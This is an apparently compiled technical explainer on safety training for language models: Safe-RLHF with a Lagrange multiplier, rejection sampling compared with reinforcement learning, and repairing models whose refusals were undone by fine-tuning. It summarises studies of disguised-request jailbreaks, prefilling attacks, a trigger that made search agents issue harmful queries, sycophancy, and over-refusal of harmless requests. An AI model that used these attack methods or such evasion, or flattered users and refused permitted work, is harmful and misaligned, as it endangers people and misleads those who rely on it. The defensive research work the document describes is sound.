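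Training aims to maximise $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is an answer's reward and $C$ is its cost. For example, a harmful answer might have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. At $\lambda=0.5$, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1, so training favours the harmful answer. At $\lambda=1$, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2, so training favours the refusal.

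### How the model and the multiplier take turns

Training alternates between the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, and $\lambda$:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished answer. A further penalty, applied at every token, discourages drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round.
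3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the scores with what a learned estimator expected. It raises the probability of tokens that led to a better combination of reward and cost than expected, and lowers the probability of the others. It gives no credit for moving a token's probability more than 10% away from its value when the policy wrote the answer, which keeps each update small.
4. The trainer compares a running average of the cost with the limit and adjusts $\lambda$.

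The rule for the last step is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar C_k-\tau\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is the running average and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes $\lambda$ slow to recover from a very low value. At $\alpha=0.04$, the setting for the later rounds, and with the average cost stuck one unit above the limit, $\lambda$ would need about 2,500 updates to climb from 0.01 to 1. The more usual rule, according to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), moves $\lambda$ itself in the direction of the violation and stops it at zero.

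### The best policy at a fixed price

If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the problem has an exact solution. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy should maximise $\mathbb{E}[R-\lambda C]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the optimum as

$$\pi^{*}_{\lambda}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

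where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}_{\lambda})$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when the policy equals $\pi^{*}_{\lambda}$.

The optimum is the reference model with every answer reweighted. A high reward raises an answer's probability, a high cost lowers it, and a small $\beta$ strengthens both effects. If two answers have the same cost, their relative odds don't depend on $\lambda$, but the odds favour the more helpful one more than under the reference model, so a refusal that offers the user some lawful help gains on a curt refusal of equal cost.

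Chittepu and colleagues also show that the average cost under $\pi^{*}_{\lambda}$ never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is minus the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$, which cannot be positive. This lets them find the right $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of prompts. At run time, they use $R-\lambda C$ to choose among sampled answers, without changing the model's weights.

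Dai and colleagues' implementation differs slightly from the textbook formula. It divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$, and its KL penalty has an effective strength of $\beta/2$, so the exponent becomes $2(R-\lambda C)/\big(\beta(1+\lambda)\big)$. The weight on cost in that exponent stays below $2/\beta$ however large $\lambda$ grows, which is 20 at their setting of $\beta=0.1$. Each update also includes some SFT on the instruction data used to train the starting model, which moves the policy further from the formula.

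### A small run

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a harmful one with reward 2 and cost 2, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −2. The reference model gives each answer half the time. Let $\beta=2$ and let the limit on average cost be −1. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the policy fully reaches $\pi^{*}_{\lambda}$ after each change of $\lambda$, and set $\alpha=1$.

Without a penalty on harm, maximising the reward would raise the share of harmful answers from 50% to 73%. The run starts at $\lambda=0.5$, where the penalty on the harmful answer's extra cost of 4 exactly cancels its extra reward of 2.

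| Step | $\lambda$ | Harmful answers | Average cost | Cost above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 34% | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 22% | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 27% | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 24% | −1.05 | −0.05 |

At the first step, the average cost is one unit above the limit, so $\ln\lambda$ rises by $0.5\times1$ and $\lambda$ goes from 0.50 to 0.82, which shifts the policy towards the refusal. After $\lambda$ rises again, the average cost drops below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and the policy becomes slightly more likely to answer. The swings shrink until $\lambda$ settles at about 1.05, with the average cost exactly at the limit. A quarter of the answers are still harmful, because the limit of −1 applies only to the average.

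Real training uses a much smaller $\alpha$ and updates the policy in small steps, so $\lambda$ changes gradually. $\lambda$ can still overshoot because the policy takes time to adjust to each change in it.

### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. It suited the experiment because it gave harmful and harmless answers to their test prompts in roughly equal numbers. They ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt from the latest model, had annotators label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran the reinforcement learning.

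Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Beaver-v1 refused to name an ideal murder weapon but discussed concealed knives and guns in its explanation. Beaver-v2 listed the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges who compared the models' answers rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgements gave leads of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

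These improvements are large, but the starting model rarely refused, which made it easy to improve. The test also closely resembled the training, because the evaluation prompts included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each round and the project's own annotators labelled the results. The test shows that the method can teach such a model to refuse, by its annotators' standard of harm.

Dai and colleagues also compared Safe-RLHF with reward shaping, which trains on $R-\nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred the Safe-RLHF model's answers.

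That last result is a little surprising given the closed form, because reward shaping with a fixed weight equal to the value at which $\lambda$ settles would have the same optimum as Safe-RLHF. The advantage probably comes either from the gaps between the tested weights or from the effect of a changing $\lambda$ on a run that stops before reaching its optimum. Safe-RLHF has a clearer practical benefit, which is that the developer sets a limit on harm and training finds the weight, so the developer does not have to guess a new one each time the reward and cost models change.

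For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues repeated the procedure with their newer data on three Alpaca models, built on Llama 1, 2 and 3. The trained models beat their starting points on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, respectively. Ordinary RLHF with a single combined ranking reached 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. Separating the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness therefore raised the win rate by between five and six points for the two newer models, but by only 0.4 points for the oldest.

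### Aligning the model before the user arrives

To use Safe-RLHF as a defence, a provider can apply it as the original safety training, much as Dai and colleagues did, and then fine-tune a copy of the model for each customer as usual.

This use needs the most human data. The provider must have prompts that provoke harmful answers, safety labels, and both kinds of ranking, preferably for answers from its own model. Dai and colleagues selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates and paid them an estimated average of between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. They describe the cost of such work as substantial. Other researchers can avoid this expense by using the published datasets, but the licence does not permit commercial use.

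Training requires running the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the cost model, which were all the same size in the 2023 experiment. According to Ji and colleagues, one machine with eight 80-gigabyte A800 or A100 GPUs can train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The provider does this training only once, however many customers later fine-tune the model, an advantage that *Antibody* attributes to alignment-stage defences generally.

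Safe-RLHF does not limit harm while the customer's examples are changing the weights, because ordinary SFT uses neither the cost model nor $\lambda$. The protection therefore lasts only as long as fine-tuning leaves the model's trained refusals intact.

### Limiting harm during the user's training

The provider can instead keep applying the limit on harm while it customises the model. The customer's task supplies the reward, such as the share of mathematics problems the model answers correctly, and the provider supplies the cost model. The provider must also add prompts that invite harmful answers, because the limit constrains only what the model writes during training, and answers to a customer's mathematics problems would contain nothing harmful for the cost model to score.

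Many customers have demonstrations of good answers but no reward. The provider could add those demonstrations to the SFT term that Dai and colleagues' training loss already contains. If a demonstration were harmful, the SFT term would raise the probability of that exact answer, while the cost penalty would lower the probability of harmful answers that the model samples. Which effect was stronger would depend on the weights of the two terms and on whether the sampled prompts resembled the demonstration's prompt.

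Under this arrangement, the provider can reuse one cost model for every customer but has to repeat the sampling, scoring and reinforcement learning for each job, which is far more work than plain SFT on a few thousand examples.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) tested a related method that needs less computation. It runs SFT on the customer's data under a limit that protects a fixed set of 5,000 safe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Only a small fraction of those pairs may lose more than a set amount of log-probability compared with the model before fine-tuning. At each step, the method computes an update from the customer's data. If that update would push the model towards breaking the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids this.

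They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-4B on mixtures in which half of the examples were harmful. When the legitimate task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the model answered 54.6% of harmful test prompts harmfully after plain SFT. The constrained version did so for 34.0%, about the same as the 35.0% measured before fine-tuning, and its task accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% for plain SFT. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers was 63.7% with plain SFT and 36.0% with the constraint. However, the constrained model's accuracy rose only from 17.0% to 26.7%, while plain SFT raised it to 63.3%.

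This kind of limit keeps a model as safe as it was at the start but does not make it safer. Entesari and Fazlyab's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test prompts before training on any of the harmful examples, and the limit kept the rate near that level.

The correction takes one extra forward and backward pass per step, which roughly doubles the training time. The safety data can take little compute to prepare. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes how to draw safety examples from the model itself and clean them up in about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU. The provider can then reuse them for other tasks.

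Entesari and Fazlyab's method measures the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of safe answers, whereas Safe-RLHF measures how harmful the model's own answers are. They leave scoring the model's own answers with a reward model to future work. Their results show that a constraint during fine-tuning can preserve safety, but not how well a constraint based on a learned cost model would work.

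### Repairing the model afterwards

The provider can also apply Safe-RLHF after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues observe that defences at this stage make no particular assumption about which data caused the damage. Safe-RLHF could therefore also repair a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after training on benign examples, which no filter would have removed.

The provider has to choose a reference model for the KL penalty. If it chooses the damaged model, the penalty helps preserve what the customer's data taught, but the repair starts from the damaged model's probabilities. If the starting model in the small run above had answered harmfully 97% of the time, as the small Llama model did on AdvBench after SFT on PureBad, it would have needed a $\lambda$ of about 2.8 instead of 1.05 to reach the same limit. The same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so a higher value could also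 make the model refuse harmless requests that the cost model scores as slightly risky. If the provider chooses the original safety-trained model, the penalty helps restore refusals but also pulls the model away from the customisation.

Repair needs harmful prompts, a cost model and a reward that covers general helpfulness. To protect the customisation properly, it also needs prompts from the customer's task and a way to score the answers. The provider would have to run the reinforcement learning once for every damaged model.

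In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that preference data of this kind can repair a model. They undid the safety training of several open models, sometimes with as few as 13 harmful examples, then retrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on fewer than a thousand examples from the Safe-RLHF project's data. They did not use Safe-RLHF itself, and their most effective method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, cost model or sampling.

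DPO restored the most safety in the Llama model after most kinds of damage, but noticeably reduced the model's general abilities. When the original attack had done little harm, further safety training occasionally made the Llama model's answers more harmful. Several methods had the same effect on Gemma, which had resisted most of the attacks. Providers would therefore benefit from measuring the damage before attempting a repair and testing the model again afterwards.

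## Dropping harmful examples compared with penalising harmful answers

The case for preferring Safe-RLHF to filtering runs as follows:

1. Dropping a harmful example removes a bad influence but never shows the model a refusal.
2. Reinforcement learning works on the answers the model actually gives, and makes the harmful ones less likely.
3. Safe-RLHF should therefore preserve safety better than filtering.

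The claim that dropping harmful examples leaves the model no refusals to train on is right for data filtering but wrong for self-sampled rejection. If a customer uploads mathematics problems and the provider removes the few harmful examples among them, none of the remaining prompts should be refused. In self-sampled rejection, when the prompts include harmful requests, many of the accepted answers are refusals, and the model trains on them, as it did in MART.

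Reinforcement learning penalises harmful answers only if the reward or cost model measures harm and the prompts draw out harmful answers. A reward for correct sums, for example, does not penalise harm. The argument also assumes that making harmful answers less likely achieves something that making accepted answers more likely does not, which is only partly true.

### When filtered SFT is reinforcement learning

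Let the reward be 1 for an answer that the classifier accepts and 0 for one that it rejects, written $a(x,y)$ as before. The expected reward on a prompt is then the current model's acceptance rate:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(x,y).$$

Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises $J$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

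$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives for any reward. To estimate it, a trainer draws $K$ answers from the current model and averages over them. A rejected answer contributes nothing. An accepted answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is exactly what SFT on that answer would contribute. SFT on every accepted self-sample therefore takes the same step as reinforcement learning with this reward, apart from a constant that the learning rate absorbs. (If the developer keeps only one accepted answer per prompt, each prompt counts equally instead of in proportion to its acceptance rate.)

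The match is exact only while the answers come from the current model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that strictly on-policy training has to collect new data after every gradient step. Rejection sampling usually takes many steps on one batch. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a comparison on tasks with checkable answers, repeated rejection sampling draws from an updated model three times, while reinforcement learning does so 300 times.

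SFT on older samples still pursues the expected reward, but less directly. Let $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be how many times likelier an answer has become since the original model wrote it. Because $u\ge 1+\log u$,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[a\,u\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[a\,(1+\log u)\big].$$

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average log-probability of the accepted answers, which is what SFT maximises. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof for a reward that is 1 for a single correct answer. The two sides are equal at the start, when $u=1$, and move apart as the model changes. An accepted answer that has become ten times more likely counts as 10 on the left and 3.3 on the right. Drawing fresh samples makes the two sides equal again.

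None of this applies to data filtering, where the user wrote the answers. It is off-policy from the first step.

### What the rejected answers add

Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer against a baseline, and answers below it get a negative weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If the classifier accepts four answers out of five, the average reward is 0.8, so each accepted answer gets +0.2 and the rejected one gets −0.8. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives +0.5 and −2. SFT would give each accepted answer a weight of 1 and ignore the rejected one.

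Despite this difference, subtracting a fixed baseline does not change the average step. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of accepted answers already lowers that of rejected ones, and the extra terms cancel over many draws. The baseline instead removes noise. If all five answers pass, SFT still raises their probability at the expense of equally good answers that it happened not to draw, whereas GRPO leaves the model unchanged.

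*Aletheia* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from training models to judge code. Its rejection sampling drew new answers after every gradient step, so it differed from reinforcement learning mainly in not using the rejected answers. Training on all correct answers gave a score of 51.20, and training on at most five per prompt gave 67.20. *Aletheia* attributes the gap to overfitting on easy prompts, which supply most of the correct answers.

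If all five answers fail, the prompt gives no training signal to SFT or to GRPO with a yes-or-no reward. Safe-RLHF has an advantage here because its cost model still ranks a harmful answer with a cost of 1 above one with a cost of 3. This would matter most for a badly damaged model. The small Llama model has a 3% safety rate after SFT on PureBad, so all five answers would be harmful 86% of the time.

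A penalty, however, does not specify a better answer. It moves probability from one harmful answer to others, mostly those that were already likely, and these may be harmful too. Penalties also need fresh samples. Training can lower the log-probability of an old rejected answer without limit, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how such negative examples can wreck the model. Removing them puts a ceiling on the objective and makes training stable. On-policy training also avoids the problem, because the model stops producing an answer once it has become rare, so the answer is no longer penalised.

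Rejection sampling can produce the policy that Safe-RLHF aims for at a fixed $\lambda$. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states that if the developer accepts each answer with probability $\exp((S-S_{\max})/\beta)$, where $S$ is the answer's score and $S_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the accepted answers follow the distribution that maximises the KL-penalised objective. For Safe-RLHF, the score is $R-\lambda C$. In the small run worked through earlier, with $\lambda$ at its final value of about 1.05, this rule accepts every refusal and a third of the harmful answers. If refusals and harmful answers are equally common before filtering, a quarter of the accepted answers are harmful, as in that run.

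The rule is rarely practical because it rejects nearly everything when $\beta$ is small, but it shows that Safe-RLHF doesn't aim for a safer model than rejection sampling does. A yes-or-no filter aims for a model that never gives an answer the classifier would reject, which is stricter than a limit on average cost. If Safe-RLHF preserves safety better, the reason must be a better judge of harm, better prompts, or how training moves the model towards its target.

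### Reinforcement learning on harmless tasks

If fresh sampling alone protected safety, reinforcement learning on an ordinary task would damage it less than SFT would, even with no penalty on harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each answer to, say, a mathematics problem as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

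Their theory sorts the possible answers to a prompt into patterns. Pattern $r$ succeeds at the task with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each pattern by $w(r)=\exp(g(r)/\beta)$ and rescales. The change in average safety is then at most

$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

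If success and safety are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and correct answers are, on average, as safe as wrong ones. Favouring correct answers therefore does not change average safety.

A mathematics reward gives every answer to a malware request the same score, so the condition easily holds for that prompt. But the theorem treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can still change its refusals.

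Cho and colleagues also bound how much safety can change when independence fails. The bound is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, and it guarantees little at the settings they used. Their $\beta$ was 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one, so small that the best policy would almost never answer wrongly. If half of the starting model's answers to a problem are correct, the bound then allows safety to change by 100 percentage points.

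The experiments are more informative. Cho and colleagues tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after RLVR. They trained some of the models themselves and took the rest from other groups. The 1,418 harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and four other sets, which covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. One automatic judge labelled each answer harmful or not, and another scored its harm from 0 to 4.

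Averaged over models and test sets, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points, while SFT raised it by 24.8 points. On the 0-to-4 scale, RLVR made no detectable difference and SFT added 0.83. The BeaverTails results, from the largest of the five sets, show where the averages come from:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
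| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

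RLVR reduced harm on this set only in the mathematics model, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before this training. In the other four cases, the rate of harmful answers rose. It rose by nearly six points in the 32-billion-parameter model, which is several times the standard error, so the claim in the paper's title that RLVR "maintains safety guardrails" is too strong for that model.

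SFT did far more damage than RLVR from the same starting point, but the comparison is between models from different studies. Other groups trained the two SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, on their own data. Although the same judges scored all the models, the difference could come from the training examples as well as the method. RLVR also has no cost model, so the result is about fresh sampling and provides little evidence about penalties.

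#### When the task reward favours harm

The independence condition can fail even when the training data is harmless, as search agents show. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer ordinary factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format, but not on safety.

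The trained models refused direct requests for something harmful about as often as the original models did, with refusal scores within a point of theirs. They often turned the request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering. But when the Llama model searched the web, it already issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

Yang and colleagues then added a trigger that made the model search before it could refuse, such as an instruction to begin with "I need to search for more information". The safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6% in the Qwen models and 69.6% in the Llama models, compared with the same models before reinforcement learning. A trained model would issue several harmful queries in a row, each about a different step of the crime, whereas the original tended to search safely and stop.

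The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for copying questions into the search box, because this tends to produce correct answers, and the habit carried over to harmful requests. A provider who checked only for refusals in ordinary conversation would miss the damage.

The same study offers some of the better evidence for penalties. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal representations that separates harmful queries from harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query's representation pointed in the harmful direction. The new reward has the same form as $R-\lambda C$ with a fixed $\lambda$. Within 200 training steps, it restored the queries' original level of safety with little loss of accuracy on the questions. A penalty along a random direction had no effect. These comparisons isolate the penalty well because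 they hold the task and training method fixed. However, Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the trigger that had exposed the problem.

The penalty worked even when all the training questions were harmless, because about a tenth of the search queries for those questions were slightly over the threshold for harmful. When the model was trained on harmful requests with the penalty but no task reward, it either stopped searching or typed a placeholder instead of a query, because it had no training signal for what a good search looked like.

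### Teaching refusals by SFT and by reinforcement learning

In other experiments, models are trained directly for safety. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. For SFT, they used the answers in STAR-1, which came from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them.

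Two models were tested on AttaQ, a set of hostile questions with answers scored from 0 to 1, and on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses prohibited requests. Higher scores are safer on both. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 |
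| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher on safety every time, by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT data mattered much more. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on another safety dataset, SafeChain, its AttaQ score fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The SFT answers also came from another model, so the experiment changes both the training method and the source of the answers. It does not compare reinforcement learning with SFT on the model's own filtered answers.

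Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and got the opposite ranking. Self-sampled rejection, with their instruction to refuse added during sampling, lowered the safety average from 48.2% to 29.7%, where lower is safer. GRPO, with a reward based on a safety classifier, lowered it only to 37.0%. GRPO kept slightly more reasoning ability, averaging 45.7% compared with 44.0% for self-sampled rejection, but took 21.3 hours instead of about three.

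GRPO had to sample refusals from a model that seldom refused, whereas the added instruction produced them on demand. Lee and colleagues also tried an on-policy method that used the same instruction. The model being trained wrote answers without the instruction, and a frozen copy given the instruction scored every token. This method reached 28.9%, less than one point better than self-sampled rejection. When both methods used the instruction, sampling new answers during training added little safety, at least in this one small model.

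#### Learning from a frozen copy

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found a larger benefit from fresh sampling. Their method teaches a model to ignore misleading additions to a prompt, such as a film script wrapped around a request for a phishing scam. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request, which it refuses. The model being trained, the student, sees the disguised version $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the method computes

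$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. A large $\delta_t$ marks a token that the teacher, looking at the plain request, would hardly have written, and training makes such tokens less likely. The method therefore supplies both the fresh samples and the negative signal. In the SFT counterpart, the teacher writes refusals in advance and the student learns to reproduce them in response to the disguised requests.

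Both versions worked well against a fixed set of disguised requests. After SFT, the three models tested gave in to 0%, 4% and 0% of them, and after on-policy training to 0%, 0% and 1%, compared with about a third before either. The difference appeared when Han and colleagues trained an attacking model against each defended one. It broke the SFT version on about 12% of harmful behaviours for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, against 0% and 1% for the on-policy version. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the two were roughly equal. (The paper's abstract gives SFT an average success rate of 87% in defence, which does not match the 5% of successful attacks in its results.)

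On-policy training also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, more than SFT did. The models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. SFT did more damage to other abilities. After SFT to defend against disguised requests, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three capability tests, while the on-policy version kept a substantial part of its ability.

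Both versions learn from the same teacher and the same prompts, so this is a fairly clean test of on-policy feedback against fixed answers. It does not separate the effect of the fresh samples from that of the negative signal, and Han and colleagues did not compare their method with RLHF, so the results apply to Safe-RLHF only by analogy.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Lee and colleagues' self-sampled rejection with an on-policy method on five reasoning models, using the same source of prompts. On average, the on-policy method scored 4.0 points higher for safety and 3.0 for reasoning. The safety gain ranged from 8.9 points on the weakest model to 0.3 on Qwen3-8B. Under the on-policy method, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often but refused fewer harmless requests.

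Part of the gain may come from the instruction given to the teacher. Fu and colleagues chose this instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each turned a harmful answer into a safe one, while the SFT version kept a standard instruction to refuse. Their on-policy method led by 5.5 points on Qwen3-0.6B. The lead was under one point in Lee and colleagues' experiment on the same model, where both methods had the same instruction. The studies also differ in other ways, including how many of the weights they trained, so the comparison is only suggestive.

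Fu and colleagues' analysis also suggests why on-policy feedback might help. The gap between the instructed teacher and the original model was largest in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model begins to refuse or comply. SFT trains on every token of a fixed answer, while the on-policy method changes the model most where teacher and student disagree. Consistent with this, the on-policy method helped most against attacks that supply the first words of a compliant answer. The success rate of these attacks fell from 8.2% to 0.4% on one model and to zero on two others. However, the on-policy method did worse than SFT on three of the five models against an attacker that kept revising its prompts after seeing the answers.

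### Rewriting harmful answers instead of dropping them

SFT can also teach refusals if the developer puts them in the data. *GR-SAP* tested this. The model wrote its own safety prompts and answers, and a guardrail model flagged the unsafe answers, usually under a tenth of the total. The experimenters then either dropped the flagged examples or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers as refusals. They added one safety example for every nine task examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and averaged the results over five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions.

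With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewriting the flagged examples reduced harm much more than dropping them. The share of harmful answers to the harmful test prompts was 6.0% when the experimenters left the examples unchanged, 5.0% when they dropped them, and 0.6% when they rewrote them. Task accuracy was about the same in all three cases.

The likely reason is that the flagged prompts are the ones the model gets wrong. Dropping them leaves examples that the model already handles well, so it learns little from SFT on them. Rewriting the harmful answers as refusals corrects the model on the same prompts a penalty would, and also shows it what to write instead. The experimenters oversampled the rewritten examples, up to half of the safety data, so some of the benefit may come from the extra weight on hard prompts. With OLMo2, which was safer to begin with, the choice made almost no difference (0.55%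 with dropping and 0.50% with rewriting).

A provider could do the same with a customer's upload, keeping each flagged prompt and replacing its answer with a refusal. However, the classifier's mistakes would then do more harm to honest customers. In the earlier example of a 1,000-example upload, plain filtering would remove 19 harmless examples, whereas this method would use them to train the model to refuse legitimate requests.

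## Classifier error in rejection sampling

A miss rate is an average over a set of harmful examples, so it does not show which ones the classifier misses. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a set of risky prompts are harmful, and the classifier raises no false alarms but misses one harmful answer in twenty. Out of every 100 answers, self-sampled rejection keeps 60 harmless ones and 2 harmful ones, so 3.2% of the training data is harmful. A second round may remove nearly all of the remaining harmful answers if the misses are random, or none of them if the misses are systematic.

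### Random and systematic misses

Misses are random if every harmful answer has the same chance $m$ of passing, whatever it contains, and the classifier judges afresh in each round. Let $h$ be the share of the model's answers that are harmful. Harmless answers pass with probability $1-f$. If SFT reaches its target exactly, the new share $h'$ satisfies

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'}=\frac{m}{1-f}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

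Each round therefore multiplies the odds of harm by $m/(1-f)$. Rare false alarms hardly affect this factor. With $m$ = 5%, a false-alarm rate of $f$ = 2% raises it from 0.050 to 0.051.

Misses are systematic if they depend on what the answer contains. Suppose the classifier always catches 38 of the 40 points of harm but never the other 2, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly. The first round gives the same result as before, but further rounds remove nothing, because the classifier passes every harmful answer the model still produces.

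| Round | Harmful answers, random misses | Harmful answers, systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.17% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 3.2% |

When false alarms remove some harmless answers, the harmful answers that the classifier always misses slowly become a larger share of what remains. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, their share would rise from 3.3% after the first round to 3.9% after the tenth.

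Most classifiers are deterministic, so their misses are not strictly random. Misses still behave much like random errors unless the missed answers share something the model could learn, such as a topic, language or tone. If they do, training can favour them over the harmful answers that the classifier caught.

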